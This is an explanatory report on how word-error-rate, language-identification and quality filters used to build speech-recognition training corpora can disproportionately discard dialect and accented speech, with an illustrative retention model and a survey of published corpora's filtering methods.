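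Scott and colleagues went further and attributed the gaps mainly to vowels. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and some pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. The recognizers' errors coincided with these features more often for African American than for white speakers. But no feature in their comparison coincided with more than nine errors for any group on any recognizer, out of totals between 593 and 3,889. Their data therefore support pronunciation in general as a cause much more strongly than these particular vowels.

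A study of natural speech found a large effect of grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, analysed 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 speakers. They looked at one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar:

- In consonant cluster reduction, a speaker drops the last consonant of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes".
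- With a null copula, a speaker leaves out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

The five recognizers had overall WERs between 28.5% and 56.4%. Utterances with a null copula had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances with "is" or "are". Recognizers were less likely to get a word right when it had a reduced cluster, but these reductions raised the WER of the utterance by 3.2 points at most. For four of the five recognizers, this effect was no longer significant when each utterance was counted only once. When an utterance had both features, their effects roughly added up.

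Mojarad and Tang suggest that this is because recognizers rely heavily on which words usually follow one another. When the final cluster in "test" is reduced, the surrounding words still help identify the word, whereas a null copula changes the word sequence. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not check what the recognizers wrote where "is" or "are" would have been. Part of the effect may also come from the recordings, since utterances with and without the copula were unevenly spread across the parts of the corpus. The null copula had a smaller effect, 3 to 9 points, in utterances that also contained a word with a final cluster.

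Mojarad and Tang's results offer another reason why lower average error rates don't close the gap. They compared two versions of the recognizer wav2vec 2.0 with the same training data. The larger version's overall WER was 5.8 points lower, but the null copula added 13.0 points to its WER, compared with 11.1 for the smaller version. Similarly, a recognizer trained on 2,500 hours of speech was slightly better overall than its counterpart trained on 250 hours, but the null copula raised its WER by more. The improvements must have come largely from other parts of the speech. It is unknown whether this holds for the largest current recognizers, because the only Whisper model in the study was very small.

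The two American studies agree that reduced consonant clusters explain little of the gap. In the Pacific Northwest recordings, white speakers reduced them about as often as African American speakers did. Neither study establishes whether pronunciation or grammar matters more, although their findings seem to conflict. Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation matters more, but their experiment used a word list, which gives speakers no chance to use dialect grammar, so it could not have detected grammar's effect. Mojarad and Tang found that one grammatical feature does more harm than one feature of pronunciation. Because they did not measure vowels, this doesn't show that grammar does more harm overall.

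The total number of errors also depends on how often a dialect feature occurs. Serditova and colleagues listened to recordings of 32 Newcastle speakers and traced 1,076 recognition errors to the dialect. About half were due to pronunciation, such as "skiing" for "skipping" or "tree" for "tray". About 5% were due to grammar, and most of the rest involved local words such as "nowt" (nothing).

Blaschke and colleagues found a similar pattern in German by checking Whisper's output word by word. Whisper made errors on 63% of the words where the dialect used a different word from Standard German, and on 20% of those where only the pronunciation or form differed. However, differences in pronunciation or form affected 47% of all words, while differences in word choice affected only 2%. In every hundred words, Whisper therefore made about nine errors on words that differed only in pronunciation or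 form and about one where the dialect used a different word.

Pronunciation thus causes many small losses of accuracy, while an unfamiliar word or construction causes a larger loss where it occurs. Either alone can push a short clip over a filter's threshold.

WER varies with speakers' age and gender as well as their dialect. In the African American English data, recognizers generally had the highest WERs on the youngest age group. On one set of utterances, a recognizer trained on 250 hours of speech had WERs 8 to 11 points lower for the three older groups than for the youngest, and about 6 points higher for men than for women. The age groups cover different ages in different parts of the corpus, so these figures may partly reflect when and where the interviews took place.

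### When a counted error isn't a recognition error

Some of the measured gap comes from the reference transcripts. The transcribers of the African American English corpus wrote "test" even when the speaker said "tes". Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often transcribed these words the way they were pronounced, and every "tes" counted as an error. They did not calculate how much this contributed to the model's WER.

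In the Newcastle study, the human transcripts kept the dialect form "me dad", and Rev AI changed it to "my dad". That is an error if the aim is to record the dialect, but many users would accept it. German dialects often put an article before a person's name, as if one said "the Mathilda". In 77% of these cases, Whisper's output differed from the Standard German text but was acceptable in informal German. Three native speakers rated Whisper's transcripts 3.9 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so its word error rate of 31% overstates how poorly it conveyed what dialect speakers said.

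Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the reference transcripts for the unscripted answers in the Nepali dataset, so the WER on those answers measures how much a recognizer's output differs from Gemini's. Only one of each participant's 22 recordings is an unscripted answer.

Beck and colleagues used a recognizer to look for mistakes in their own human transcripts, much as a filter does. They flagged the 10% of segments where the recognizer had high confidence in output that differed from the transcript by at least four words. Transcribers reviewed these segments and found minor faults in about 40% of them. The transcripts of the other 60% or so needed no correction, despite the recognizer's high confidence in different output. Beck and colleagues do not report which accents the flagged segments came from.

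## How much speech does an error threshold remove from each group?

A filter keeps or discards each clip separately, so a gap in average word error rate (WER) doesn't directly show how much of each group's speech is lost. With a 10% threshold, a dialect with an average WER of 15% may still have many clips that pass, and standard speech with an average of 5% will have some that fail. A simple model can convert average error rates into retention rates, but it is only an illustration with invented numbers, and real errors differ from it in important ways.

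### Twenty words and a threshold

Suppose every clip in the training pool has 20 words and a correct transcript. The filtering model gets each word wrong independently, with probability p. Speakers of one dialect supply 5% of the clips. For them p is 15%, and for majority speakers it is 5%. Gaps this large do occur. Several of the recognizers that Beck and colleagues tested had a WER more than 10 percentage points higher on their worst accent than on their best.

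The number of errors in a clip then follows the binomial distribution. If the threshold allows at most k errors in n words, the retention rate is:

R = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), adding the terms from i = 0 to i = k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n words are wrong. A 10% threshold allows two errors in 20 words. Among the dialect clips, 3.9% have no errors, 13.7% have one and 22.9% have two, so about 40% pass. The same sum for the majority gives 92%. The dialect's share of the filtered corpus is therefore:

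(0.05 × 0.405) / (0.05 × 0.405 + 0.95 × 0.925) ≈ 2.3%

| Threshold | Errors allowed | Majority clips kept | Dialect clips kept | Dialect share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 36% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1 | 74% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 92% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 99.7% | 83% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 6 | over 99.9% | 98% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.0% |

The dialect's WER is three times the majority's in every row, but the shares of clips removed don't follow that ratio. At a 10% threshold, the filter removes 60% of the dialect's clips and 8% of the majority's. Raising the threshold to 20% would restore more than two fifths of the dialect's clips and less than a tenth of the majority's.

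The strict rows are realistic. *GigaSpeech* (Chen, Chai et al., 2021) capped the WER at 4% in its largest English training set and at 0% in the smaller ones. Either cap excludes a 20-word clip with a single error.

### Who is among the rejects?

Real pools also contain bad pairs, whose text doesn't match the audio. If 10% of the pairs in each group are bad and the filter removes 95% of them, the 10% threshold divides 1,000 pairs from each group as follows.

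| | Majority | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Good pairs kept | 832 | 364 |
| Good pairs rejected | 68 | 536 |
| Bad pairs kept | 5 | 5 |
| Bad pairs rejected | 95 | 95 |
| Good pairs as a share of all rejects | 42% | 85% |

With the same filter and threshold, a rejection is thus decent evidence of a bad pair for a majority speaker but poor evidence for a dialect speaker. Even if dialect captions were worse than the others, with 30% of the dialect pairs bad, good pairs would still make up about 59% of the dialect rejects.

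The builders could easily miss this. Across the whole corpus, the share of bad pairs falls from 10% to 0.6%, which looks like a success. If the builders listened to 100 random rejects, they would find about 51 bad pairs, 35 good pairs from majority speakers and only 14 good pairs from dialect speakers, because the dialect was rare in the original pool.

### Real errors come in clumps

The binomial formula treats every word as an independent draw. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) explains why this is only an approximation. Insertions can give a clip more errors than words, and clips by the same speaker tend to have similar error rates, which makes errors more uneven than the formula predicts.

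Suppose the recognizer has a WER of 5% on half of the dialect speakers and 25% on the other half. The average is still 15%. At a 10% threshold, 92% of the clips from the first half pass, but only 9% of those from the second. The overall retention rate rises from 40% to 51%, but about nine in ten of the retained dialect clips now come from speakers whom the recognizer already transcribed as accurately as the majority. If those speakers are also the ones whose speech is closest to the standard, the filter removes much of the dialect even though many clips with its label remain.

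*Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) calculates a small Whisper model's word error rate (WER) for groups of recordings that stand in for individual speakers. On LibriSpeech, the groups had an average WER of 5%, and 4.8% of them had a WER above 10%. On Common Voice, 25.5% of the groups were above 10%. The comparison doesn't show how many of these speakers had an unfamiliar accent.

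Errors are also concentrated in particular clips. In a test on Kikuyu, a language of Kenya, *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) reports that 22.8% of 6,910 samples had a WER below 10%, while 16.4% were in a category with extremely high error rates. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested recognizers on dysarthria, speech impaired by a motor disorder. For the most severely affected speakers, between 15% and 38% of utterances reached the study's cap of 100% WER, depending on the recognizer. Dysarthria is not a dialect, but the result shows that a recognizer can fail on a whole utterance rather than on isolated words.

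This matters most for loose thresholds. Direct evidence indicates that a 50% threshold may not be as harmless as the table suggests. A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues also counted the samples in which a recognizer got at least half the words wrong. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, these made up over 20% of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The samples averaged 15 seconds, or roughly 40 words at an ordinary speaking rate. For clips of that length, the binomial formula predicts about 4% for Black speakers and one in 100,000 for white speakers, using the study's average WERs of 35% and 19%.

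Koenecke and colleagues tested recognizers rather than building a corpus. A filter that used those recognizers with a 50% error threshold, and kept 80% of one group's speech and 98% of everyone else's, would have reduced that group's share from 5% of the pool to about 4% of the corpus. Current recognizers make fewer errors, so the same threshold would probably remove less speech today.

An error threshold would raise some minority groups' share of a corpus. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that several groups of non-native English speakers in the Fair-speech collection had a lower WER than average.

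### Short clips and repeated filters

Clip length also affects how much speech the threshold removes, because a clip can only contain a whole number of errors. The next table applies the 10% threshold and the original error rates of 5% and 15% to clips of different lengths.

| Words in clip | Errors allowed | Majority clips kept | Dialect clips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 86% | 61% |
| 9 | 0 | 63% | 23% |
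| 10 | 1 | 91% | 54% |
| 19 | 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 92% | 40% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 10% |

Adding one word to a short clip can double a dialect speaker's chance of having it stay in the corpus. In long clips, one word matters less, and each clip's WER is close to the speaker's average. A threshold between the two groups' averages then separates them almost completely. Corpus builders who cut their audio into longer segments may therefore lose more dialect speech at the same threshold, at least if errors are as independent as the model assumes.

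A pipeline usually has several filters, and their retention rates multiply. Suppose two more checks follow the error threshold, and each passes 95% of the majority clips and 80% of the dialect clips that reach it. Neither check looks severe by itself, but after all three filters the majority keeps 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 83%, of its clips, and the dialect keeps 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 26%. The dialect's share of the corpus drops to 1.6%.

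The 80% rate has to be measured on clips that survived the earlier steps. If builders measured each check on the full pool, they couldn't just multiply the rates, because the checks may reject the same clips. If the two extra checks rejected only clips that earlier steps had already removed, 40% of the dialect speech would survive, but hardly any would be left if no two checks rejected the same clip.

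Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) show in *GigaSpeech 3* how much speech repeated filtering can remove. They collected about 80,000 hours of web audio in five Arabic dialects and used speech recognizers to transcribe it for training. For Algerian, Iraqi and Egyptian Arabic, they filtered the data once and kept 64% to 70% of the hours. Saudi and Syrian Arabic went through four more rounds of filtering and retraining, which left 22% of the Saudi hours and 29% of the Syrian hours. Five successive cuts of about a quarter each would have roughly the same effect. Nobody checked how many of the discarded hours were valid speech that was hard to recognize.

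### When the survivors train the next filter

Filtering may also affect later corpora, because today's recognizer often becomes tomorrow's filtering model. The loop would work like this:

1. A recognizer that has learned little of a dialect filters a pool and discards most of the dialect clips.
2. Builders train a new recognizer on what is left. It hears less of the dialect than the pool contained, and mostly the clips that the old recognizer could already transcribe.
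3. The new recognizer improves on majority speech but falls behind on the dialect.
4. Builders use it to filter the next pool, and it discards even more of the dialect.

Suppose the dialect's WER in the example rises from 15% to 20% in the third step, while the majority's stays at 5%. The builders collect a fresh pool, again with 5% dialect speech, and apply the 10% threshold. This time 21% of the dialect clips pass, and the dialect's share of the new corpus is about 1.2%, down from 2.3% in the first round.

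The rise to 20% is an assumption, and the loop depends on it. If the new recognizer instead had a WER of 10% on the dialect and 3% on majority speech, 68% of the dialect clips would pass, and the dialect would make up 3.5% of the corpus. The filter would still favour the majority, but less than before.

An improvement is plausible because the filter can discard much of the dialect speech and still leave more hours of it than the first recognizer learned from. If the first recognizer learned from 20 hours of the dialect, and it keeps 40% of the 500 hours of dialect speech in a 10,000-hour pool, the next recognizer gets 200 hours, ten times as much. The WER could well fall, though the gain will be smaller than the tenfold increase suggests if the 200 hours contain few of the dialect's unfamiliar sounds and constructions.

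### Has anyone measured the loop?

No published experiment appears to have tracked a dialect's share of a mixed corpus through several rounds of filtering and retraining, although researchers have observed some of the steps separately.

A filter tends to favour speech that resembles its training data. *Improving Noisy Student Training on Non-target Domain Data for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a Mandarin recognizer trained on 178 hours of speech on subjects such as finance, sports and news. When applied to a collection of web audio, its filter was more likely to remove drama and variety shows than readings and news. Some of the removed material was music, and the comparison was between types of programme, not dialects.

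There is also evidence that a new recognizer can inherit an old one's mistakes on accented speech. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Whisper models on machine-generated transcripts of English with ten African accents. In one training clip from an Ijaw speaker, the model that produced the transcripts had turned "survived" into "as a vif". After training, the new model wrote "is a vice" for "survives", a word it had transcribed correctly before.

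Pseudo-labels still reduced the small model's average WER over the ten accents from 54.9% to 47.2%. Discarding low-confidence transcripts raised that average to 48.8%, and raised WER on Hausa-accented English from 58.2% to 78.3%. For the tiny model, the filter lowered the average from 89.3% to 88.7%. These results come from a single round, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many clips of each accent the filter removed.

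A similar pattern in other fields gives the loop some theoretical support. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied image and text classifiers that learn partly from their own labels. Categories with high initial accuracy tended to gain the most, while those with low initial accuracy gained little or even got worse. This happens because the classifier gives a weak category more wrong labels and then learns from them. The same effect should occur in speech recognizers trained on pseudo-labels, but with human captions the harm comes mainly from the clips the filter removes.

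Most experiments with several rounds report improvements. In *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition* (2020), a recognizer trained on 100 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech audio labelled another 860 hours, and the researchers trained a new model on all of it. Over three rounds, the WER on a test set from the "other" half fell from 27.8% to 17.1%, 15.8% and 15.1%. Repeated labelling can therefore help with harder speech when nobody discards it, but it doesn't always help. In *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (2019), the acoustic model stopped improving after the second pass, and adding badly transcribed speech made recognition worse.

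Whether errors shrink or grow with repeated training may depend on the recognizer's language model, which learns likely word sequences from written text. Wallington, Kershenbaum and colleagues warn in *On the Learning Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Training for ASR* that confidence filters may select only the easiest utterances and reinforce the first model's predictions. They tested repeated training on 400 hours of Tagalog videos, with each model labeling the next portion of the audio. With a good language model, even a poor acoustic model recovered, and more rounds helped. With their worst language model, dividing the audio into portions of less than 200 hours made the system worse.

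If this also holds for dialects, a recognizer could learn unfamiliar pronunciation more easily than unfamiliar grammar through repeated training, because a language model built from standard text would keep biasing the transcript towards standard grammar. Wallington and colleagues didn't test this, and they filtered whole videos, not single clips.

Builders can also weaken the loop by keeping older data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested this with models that generate text, molecules or images. The models got steadily worse when the previous model's output replaced the old data in each round, but not when it was added to the original data. By analogy, keeping a small set of hand-transcribed dialect speech in every round of training could stop a recognizer from drifting.

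Another option, used in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026), is to train the filtering model on the pool before removing anything. The paper's rationale is that such a model should recognize all kinds of speech in the pool, while the pool is too large for it to memorize the wrong captions. The dialect clips then help train the model that filters them. According to the paper, the method still confuses some recognition errors with bad labels, and removing hard samples could make the final recognizer less robust.

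The Arabic corpus comes closest to a test of the full loop on dialects. The WER fell in every round, from 13.1% to 12.1% for Saudi Arabic and from 15.0% to 14.3% for Syrian between the first and last models trained on the selected data. But the conditions were favourable. Liu and colleagues started with about 60 hours of hand-transcribed speech in each dialect and kept the dialects in separate pools, so no majority could crowd them out. They refined only these two because the method needs an accurate labeling model, and the models for the other three dialects had WERs of 31% to 38%. Each country also has regional varieties of its own, and the results don't show whether recognition improved for speakers of those varieties or whether their speech was discarded.

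## What filters do published speech corpora use?

How much dialect speech a filter removes depends on its threshold and on how well the filtering model works on the dialect. Published corpora differ widely in both. Some builders train a recognizer on the speech they want to check, while others use an existing general model.

### Filters trained on the builders' own data

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS) trained a separate filtering model for each language. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project built its corpus from readings of the New Testament. It started with 1,306 recordings that came with text, in 1,130 languages. Most recordings have a single reader. Some readers paraphrase the text or add their own interpretation, so the text is not always an exact transcript.

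The researchers cut the recordings into verses, trained each recognizer on half of them, and had it transcribe the other half. They removed verses with a character error rate (CER) above 10%, which made up 1.7% of all samples. Then they dropped every recording with a CER above 5% on a set of verses set aside for checking. They kept 1,239 recordings in 1,107 languages.

Each recognizer was trained on recordings with the same reader and spelling as those it later checked, so its training data included the reader's dialect. Where Pratap and colleagues had recordings of a language in several dialects, they also treated the dialects as separate languages for speech recognition. For example, they had recordings of Poqomchi', a Mayan language, in a western and an eastern dialect, and neither dialect had to pass a recognizer trained mostly on the other.

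Dropping whole recordings is less selective. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that a high character error rate can come from bad samples in the training half as well as in the half being checked. If a language had only one recording, dropping it removed the language from the corpus.

The MMS researchers also compared their method with that of CMU Wilderness, an older corpus of New Testament readings, by applying both to the same recordings. Of 26.5 hours of Telugu, the MMS method kept 26.2 hours and the older one 11.1. Recognizers trained on the MMS selection had character error rates 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points lower, depending on the language. The two methods match text to audio differently, so the extra hours may not be the only reason for the lower error rates, but discarding more speech clearly wasn't necessary for good results.

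OpenAI's filter for Whisper used error rates only to decide which sources of recordings people should inspect. Radford and colleagues trained a first model on their web data, calculated its error rate for each source, and then inspected sources by hand, giving priority to large ones with high error rates. Many had incomplete or badly aligned transcripts, or machine-written captions that earlier rules had missed. An inspector who understands a dialect can tell whether a high error rate comes from the dialect or from a wrong caption. Radford and colleagues don't report how many sources they removed or how much speech these contained.

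Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* has the loosest thresholds. Meta paid people to record and transcribe spontaneous speech in about 350 languages, then checked the results with a large recognizer trained on part of the project's own data. It removed clips whose word error rate (WER) exceeded a threshold of 150% to 250%, depending on the source. The number of errors can't exceed the number of words in the longer transcript, whether the recognizer's or the human's, so a WER above 150% means the recognizer wrote more than 1.5 times as many words as the human transcriber.

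One rejected clip has a seven-word reference transcript. The recognizer output almost the same seven words and then 30 more, for a WER of 443%, and its transcript matched the audio better than the reference did. If a recognizer instead outputs the right number of words but gets every one wrong, the WER is 100% and the clip stays. Such thresholds should almost never remove dialect speech with a complete transcript. They also keep unrelated captions about as long as the speech, but the team found mismatched pairs to be rare in its commissioned recordings.

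### General recognizers from outside

Web captions contain many more wrong texts. Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM v4*, cleaned the second version of YODAS, the collection of captioned YouTube audio, to train a series of openly documented recognizers. They began with 370,000 hours in 149 languages and cleaned them in three steps:

1. An existing multilingual recognizer realigned the captions with the audio, and software cut the recordings into pieces of up to 30 seconds. This left 345,000 hours in 83 languages, because the recognizer supported only some of the 149.
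2. Two language-identification models, one for audio and one for text, had to agree with the language label. This left 284,000 hours in 75 languages.
3. The researchers ranked the short utterances in each language by how well the text fitted the audio according to the recognizer. They discarded every 30-second piece that contained an utterance from the lowest-scoring 10%. This left 166,000 hours.

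The last step removed 41% of the remaining hours, even though only the lowest-scoring tenth of utterances had failed, because a piece passed only if all its utterances did. If a piece contains five utterances and each independently has a 90% chance of passing, the piece has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing, which is close to the share of hours kept. If 20% of a dialect's utterances fell into the lowest-scoring tenth, the chance for a five-utterance piece in that dialect would drop to 0.8⁵, or 33%.

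Ranking each language separately protects languages that the recognizer transcribes poorly. In the ten largest languages, the last step kept between 55% and 63% of the hours. Separate ranking does not protect a dialect that shares a language label with the standard variety, because the dialect's utterances are ranked against standard speech.

When Peng and colleagues trained a model without the final 10% cut, its WER on short recordings was above 100% in nine of the 11 languages they tested, often because it repeated the same few words. With the cut, the WERs ranged from 16% to 55%. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure in their experiments with YODAS v3, where it mostly made results worse. Discarding the lowest-scoring 30%, for example, raised the WER on French from 17.2% to 21.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the newer captions are more accurate. If so, the filter that Peng and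 colleagues' data needed may be too strict for YODAS v3.

For NVIDIA's Granary corpus, Koluguri and colleagues used Whisper Large v3, rather than captions, to transcribe about 1.06 million hours of audio in 25 European languages. They kept 643,000 hours, or 60.7%. They removed audio that Whisper assigned to the wrong language and looked for signs that Whisper had invented text, such as repeated phrases or "Thank you very much" where nobody was speaking. They also removed clips with unusually few or many characters for their length, on the assumption that these might contain no speech, a bad transcript, or "unusual speech patterns". A clip of a very slow or fast speaker could be removed under this rule even if Whisper had transcribed every word correctly.

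No step in Granary compares Whisper's text with an independent transcript. The northern English farmer's misheard sentence, with "odd you" for "owd yow", would probably pass the filters because it is in English, has no repetitions, and is a normal length. Filters of this type may therefore keep dialect speech with the wrong text attached.

A third corpus shows how much the human transcripts matter. *EuroSpeech* (Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) matched recordings from 22 European parliaments with the official transcripts, using Whisper Turbo for every language except Maltese, which had a specially trained model. The paper reports how much audio passes at three CER thresholds, and the table gives the share of aligned hours kept for five of the parliaments.

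| Parliament | CER below 30% | CER below 20% | CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 73% | 50% | 23% |
| Iceland | 61% | 41% | 11% |
| France | 54% | 41% | 25% |
| Malta | 39% | 19% | 4% |

The recognizer's weakness in Icelandic may partly explain Iceland's low figure, since Whisper Turbo had a WER of 20% on a separate test of read sentences. *WorldSpeech* (2026), another corpus made largely from parliamentary recordings, also reports that much less audio can be matched when the first recognizer is weak. But France's figure at the 20% threshold is no higher than Iceland's, and Whisper is good at French. Peng and colleagues measured a WER of 4.8% for Whisper Large v3 on French audiobooks. The French losses are more likely due to the transcripts, since parliaments often publish edited versions of what members said.

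### Two recognizers that must agree

AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech recognition, collected human transcripts from several sources for its Universal-1 model and found that some were wrong. It filtered them by comparing them with a recognizer's output, using the word error rate (WER), runs of deleted words, and a language check. About 188,000 hours passed. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (Ramirez, Chkhetiani et al., 2024) describes this process but gives neither the thresholds nor the amount removed.

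They also had untranscribed audio in English, Spanish, German and French. Two recognizers transcribed it, and the researchers discarded a sample if the WER between the two outputs was above 20%. This left 1.62 million hours of pseudo-labelled speech, two thirds of it English. Again, the paper doesn't report how much audio they started with.

A 20% limit on disagreement between two recognizers is stricter than a 20% limit on one recognizer's errors, because both recognizers' mistakes count. Suppose they make mistakes independently and never write the same wrong word. If each gets 5% of the words wrong, they disagree on about 10%, well within the limit. If each gets 15% wrong, they disagree on about 28%, so the filter would often reject the speech even though both recognizers get most of it right.

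*PersianVox* (Zouashkiani, Khalesi et al., 2026), a Persian corpus intended for speech synthesis, used tighter limits. Its two recognizers had to agree to within a CER of 12.5% and a WER of 15%, and the first and last few characters had to match reasonably well. This reduced the corpus from 3,843 to 2,409 hours, a loss of 37%. The researchers chose two types of recognizer because they tend to make different mistakes, which should also make them disagree more often when a dialect is hard for both.

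### NVIDIA's example thresholds

Corpus builders who use ready-made software may copy the threshold from its instructions. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, has no single default. NVIDIA advises users to start at a word error rate (WER) of about 50% and lower the limit gradually, though the worked example on its WER filtering page uses 30%.

A separate NVIDIA tutorial runs an Armenian recognizer on a small set of Armenian recordings and filters the clips by word error rate. The maximum is 75% in the versions for releases 25.09 and 26.04, but 5.5% on a page without a release number. At 5.5%, a clip of 18 words or fewer fails if the recognizer makes a single mistake, whereas at 75% an 18-word clip passes even if the recognizer gets 13 words wrong. These numbers come from teaching material and don't show which threshold any particular corpus used.

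The page on WER filtering suggests looser limits for conversation than for read speech, because informal language, hesitations and background noise raise the WER. It counts a WER of up to 25% as "good" in general and up to 35% for conversation. The same reasoning would apply to dialects, but the page doesn't mention them.

### Comparing the filters

The table includes one corpus not described above, the English web data that Ngo and colleagues collected for OLMoASR. The share removed is for the filter in the same row, except for Granary, where it is for the whole pipeline.

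| Corpus or model | Filtering model | What it removes | Share removed | Losses reported by speaker group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | One per language, trained on half the data | CER above 10%, then recordings above 5% | 1.7% of samples, then whole recordings | No |
| Whisper | First version of the model itself | Sources that people judge to be poor | Not reported | No |
| Omnilingual ASR | Multilingual, trained on the team's data | WER above 150–250% | Not reported, but described as rare | No |
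| OWSM v4 | Multilingual, from outside | Pieces with an utterance in the lowest-scoring 10% | 41% of hours | No, only by language |
| Granary | Whisper Large v3 | Wrong language, signs of invented text, odd text length | 39% of hours | No, only by source corpus |
| EuroSpeech | Whisper Turbo | CER of 20% or more | 35% of hours | No, only by country |
| Universal-1 | Two recognizers | Disagreement above 20% WER | Not reported | No |
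| PersianVox | Two Persian recognizers | Disagreement of 12.5% CER or 15% WER, or more | 37% of hours | No |
| OLMoASR | Machine transcripts | Captions that don't fit the speech | 54.8% of hours in one test | No |

The same threshold can remove very different amounts of speech. A limit of 10% on character error rate removed 1.7% of the samples in MMS, but it would remove 59% of the hours in EuroSpeech. In MMS, the readers mostly followed a fixed text, and the recognizers had been trained on the same recordings. In EuroSpeech, the transcripts were edited records of debates, and an outside model checked them. A threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much speech a corpus lost unless the builders also describe the transcripts and the filtering model.

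A caption unrelated to the audio usually shares few words with it, so the word error rate is close to 100% or higher. A threshold of 75% would remove most such captions and keep a clip in which the recognizer got half the words wrong. It could still remove dialect speech that the recognizer gets almost entirely wrong.

A filter that rejects recordings with a WER above 30% would remove some ordinary dialect speech. Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 31% on the German dialect stories, and the best recognizer in the Newcastle study had 32%. Many of the German recordings would fail the filter if their reference transcripts were in the standard language, and many of the Newcastle recordings would fail if theirs were faithful to the speech. Limits of 5% or 10% would remove even more, unless the filtering model had learned the dialect.

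Wrong captions alone may not explain losses of a third or more. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* reports character error rates (CERs) for 72 million samples of Japanese web speech. About 4% had a CER of 100% or more, which the paper attributes to text unrelated to the speech. A quarter had a CER of 2.9% or less, so their captions were almost certainly correct. The remaining 70% or so were in between, and some of these may be correctly captioned speech that the model misrecognized. If other web collections are similar, a filter that removes 40% of the audio must discard much of this middle group.

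Corpus builders can also filter for specific faults without measuring transcript errors. *Whilter* (Ravenscroft, Close and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to flag clips that contain music, several speakers, or a language other than the intended one. The classifier doesn't reject a clip merely because a recognizer misheard it, but it can't detect a wrong caption.

### What the builders report

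None of these documents gives retention rates for dialects, accents or other groups of speakers, though the newer ones otherwise give fairly full details of their filtering. Peng and colleagues list the hours that remain at five thresholds, with separate figures for the ten largest languages. Zouashkiani and colleagues give the hours left after each stage. NVIDIA's *Granary Dataset Creation Pipeline* provides the settings for Granary, so other researchers can run the filters on their own recordings and compare the results across groups. That is harder with Universal-1 because Ramirez and colleagues don't identify the two recognizers.

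Web collections rarely contain the information needed to break them down by dialect. Chen and colleagues list the language, number of views and description of each YODAS v3 video, among other details, but nothing about the speaker. Pfisterer and colleagues expect little dialect variation in EuroSpeech, which they mention as a limitation, because members of parliament tend to speak the standard language. They also warn that alignment quality depends on the recognizer, but they don't examine whether the filter reduced the variation further.

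*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes more detailed record-keeping for recordings in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. The software saves the number of items skipped for each reason, along with counts by type of recording, subject area and recorder. It skips items for missing audio, unusable transcripts or excessive length, but not for high error rates. A similar log would let corpus builders who do use an error threshold see which kinds of recordings it removes.

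Without such records, a large loss of audio is not evidence that a filter removed dialect speech. Koluguri and colleagues kept only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian audio from YODAS, but they attribute this to wrong language labels. Speech that a filter seems likely to remove can also survive. Peng and colleagues required the audio, the text and the label to agree on a single language, yet *CS-YODAS* (2026) found in their cleaned data utterances that switch between languages. Nobody has reported how many such utterances the data contained before cleaning, so the share that survived is unknown.

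## Do language-identification and quality scores also reject accented speech?

Builders often discard audio before they compare any transcript with a caption. A program can remove the sheep farmer's segments from the pool because it labels her speech as a language other than English, rates the sound as poor, or detects no speech. Her daughter's captions don't affect the last two decisions. There is strong evidence that language identification (LID) is biased against foreign accents. There is less evidence of bias in quality scores, and almost none in speech detection.

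### How a program guesses the language

A language-identification (LID) model converts a recording into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a fraction of a second of sound. It usually combines them into one vector for the whole clip, for example by averaging. A final layer turns that vector into a probability for each language on the model's list, and the most probable language becomes the label.

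Language-identification (LID) models learn from labelled recordings. In *VoxLingua107*, Valk and Alumäe (2020) collected YouTube audio in 107 languages by searching for phrases from each language's Wikipedia. Volunteers checked a sample and found that about 15% of the segments were not in the expected language. Valk and Alumäe then trained a model on the collection and used it to remove doubtful segments. This cut the share of wrong labels to 2% but also removed a tenth of the correctly labelled segments. They did not examine whose speech was in those segments, so accented speech may already be scarce in the data used to train LID models.

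Corpus builders use language-identification models because a caption in a different language from the audio is often a translation, which would teach a recognizer to translate instead of transcribe. Ngo and colleagues labelled their audio with a model trained on VoxLingua107, and their English-only rule reduced the collection from about 2.4 million to 2.0 million hours. Koluguri and colleagues used Whisper to identify the language and also discarded European Parliament samples when Whisper's confidence in the language was below 80%. They report that removing mismatched audio made their recognizer significantly better.

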